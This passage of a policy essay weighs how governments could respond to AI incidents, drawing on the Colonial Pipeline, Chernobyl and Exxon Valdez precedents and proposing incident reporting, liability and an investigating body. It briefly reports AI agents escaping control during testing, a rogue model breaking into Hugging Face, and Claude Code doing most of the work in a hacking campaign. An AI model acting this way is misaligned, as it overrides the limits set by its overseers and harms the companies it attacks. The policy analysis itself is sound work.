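One of the events they considered, a cyberattack that used AI to disrupt an essential service, easily meets the first criterion. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, before capable AI agents existed. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its Claude Code tool had done most of the work on its own.

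The attack would have to disrupt daily life to make a strong impression. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attacks were more technically sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

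A cyberattack would be less likely to surprise people, since they have heard about cyberattacks for years and seem to have grown used to them. An attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and a month later nobody had confirmed whether the attackers used AI.

Investigators could often show that AI was involved. Hackers who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 changed their code so quickly that they were clearly using AI. Finding out whose model it was may be much harder. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A criminal running a downloaded model would have no reason to come forward.

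Backlash against AI development is the least likely part. Developers would say that defenders need the same tools as attackers, as Anthropic did after the 2025 campaign. If a hostile government was behind the attack, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that government.

Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA, which also oversees pipeline security, ordered major pipeline companies to report cyberattacks to the government. Officials had the legal power to do this and could do it cheaply. After an attack that used AI, they would probably make similar rules for power and water companies. Those rules would be useful but would do little about models that escape during testing.

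### How AI differs from earlier dangers

Investigators can often find out which AI system caused harm without finding out why. After a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a 1967 launch rehearsal, engineers traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. They understood every part well enough to redesign the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't do the same with their models, because they train them instead of building them part by part. When a model misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

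This would make it hard to write technical standards that prevent a particular failure. But AI rules on reporting, monitoring and access to evidence would not have to wait for a full explanation, just as the Chernobyl treaties did not have to.

A pandemic that someone created with AI would be harder to trace than a cyberattack. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look like a natural one. The best evidence might be a user's conversations with a chatbot, which the chatbot's developer may have deleted.

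AI also differs from most earlier dangers because companies can offer more of it as the remedy. Nobody proposed building more reactors to protect against a meltdown, but AI could help scientists design a vaccine after a pandemic begins, and it can find software flaws before attackers do. These benefits are real, so governments can't dismiss the argument for more AI as a sales pitch. The closest precedent in this history is Republican legislatures loosening gun laws after mass shootings.

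Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder still. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September 2026 disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The Cold War suggests that rivals can still agree on some things. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, limited nuclear tests, promised to report nuclear accidents and worked to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. But none of these agreements required either country to give up its most valuable technology, which a halt to advanced AI might do.

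Finally, AI may develop too fast for the usual process of reform. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the treaty on reactor safety came eight years after Chernobyl. Those delays mattered less because tankers and reactors changed slowly. An AI law could be out of date by the time it took effect, or a dangerous system could appear before then.

Fast progress can also make people complacent if it comes in many small steps. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw climate change as more serious when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. Regulators could do the same for AI by reporting whether models have crossed a threshold, such as escaping from a standard test environment.

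### What governments could prepare

Legislators can draft bills for several kinds of incident before they happen. A bill can arrive quickly and still fit an incident only in part, as the AI Kill Switch Act did with the Hugging Face incident. Having several narrower drafts ready, for example on monitoring, testing and liability, would give legislators a better chance of matching the remedy to the event.

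Some of these measures may attract wider support than others. Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the Kill Switch Act, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley summed up the case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it", Liu reports. Liability would encourage companies to be careful, but it has less effect on near misses, which leave little damage to pay for. It also can't fully deter a disaster that would cost more than a company is worth.

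Incident reporting is probably the most urgent measure, because governments can't respond to warnings they never hear about. In a later report, CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI law covered the Hugging Face incident but might not cover future ones.

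A good reporting law would include near misses and require someone to look for patterns in them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* points out that under EU rules for banks and other financial firms, several minor technology failures with the same root cause can already count as one major incident. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that repeatedly lost control of its agents during testing might have to report those failures before any agent reached another company's computers.

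Governments also need an investigating body with its own technical staff. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a useful model because it investigates transport accidents but does not regulate the companies, so it can criticise regulators as well as companies. An AI equivalent would need a legal right to see models, internal messages and records of what the models did, and companies would have to preserve this evidence. It should also publish its findings for other developers, since the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

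Governments could choose an organisation now to host talks on an international agreement and have it draft a text, so that negotiators have a starting point, as they did after Chernobyl. No AI organisation yet combines technical staff, legal expertise and broad membership as the IAEA does. A modest first agreement could require countries to warn one another when an AI system escapes control and might affect computers abroad. It would cost governments little, and rivals could accept it without revealing how their best models work.

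Any rules should be easy to tighten, as the Montreal Protocol's were. An AI law could let a regulator require outside approval for a type of test after a certain number of escapes. Setting that number in the law would partly answer Gwern's objection, because legislators would decide what counts as a warning before anyone had a reason to explain it away. But companies might avoid looking for incidents that would trigger stricter rules, so the regulator would need to run some tests itself.

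The regulator should also be able to relax the rules if a danger turns out to be smaller than expected, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. That would reduce the risk of the lasting overreaction that CNAS fears and might make cautious legislators more willing to act early.
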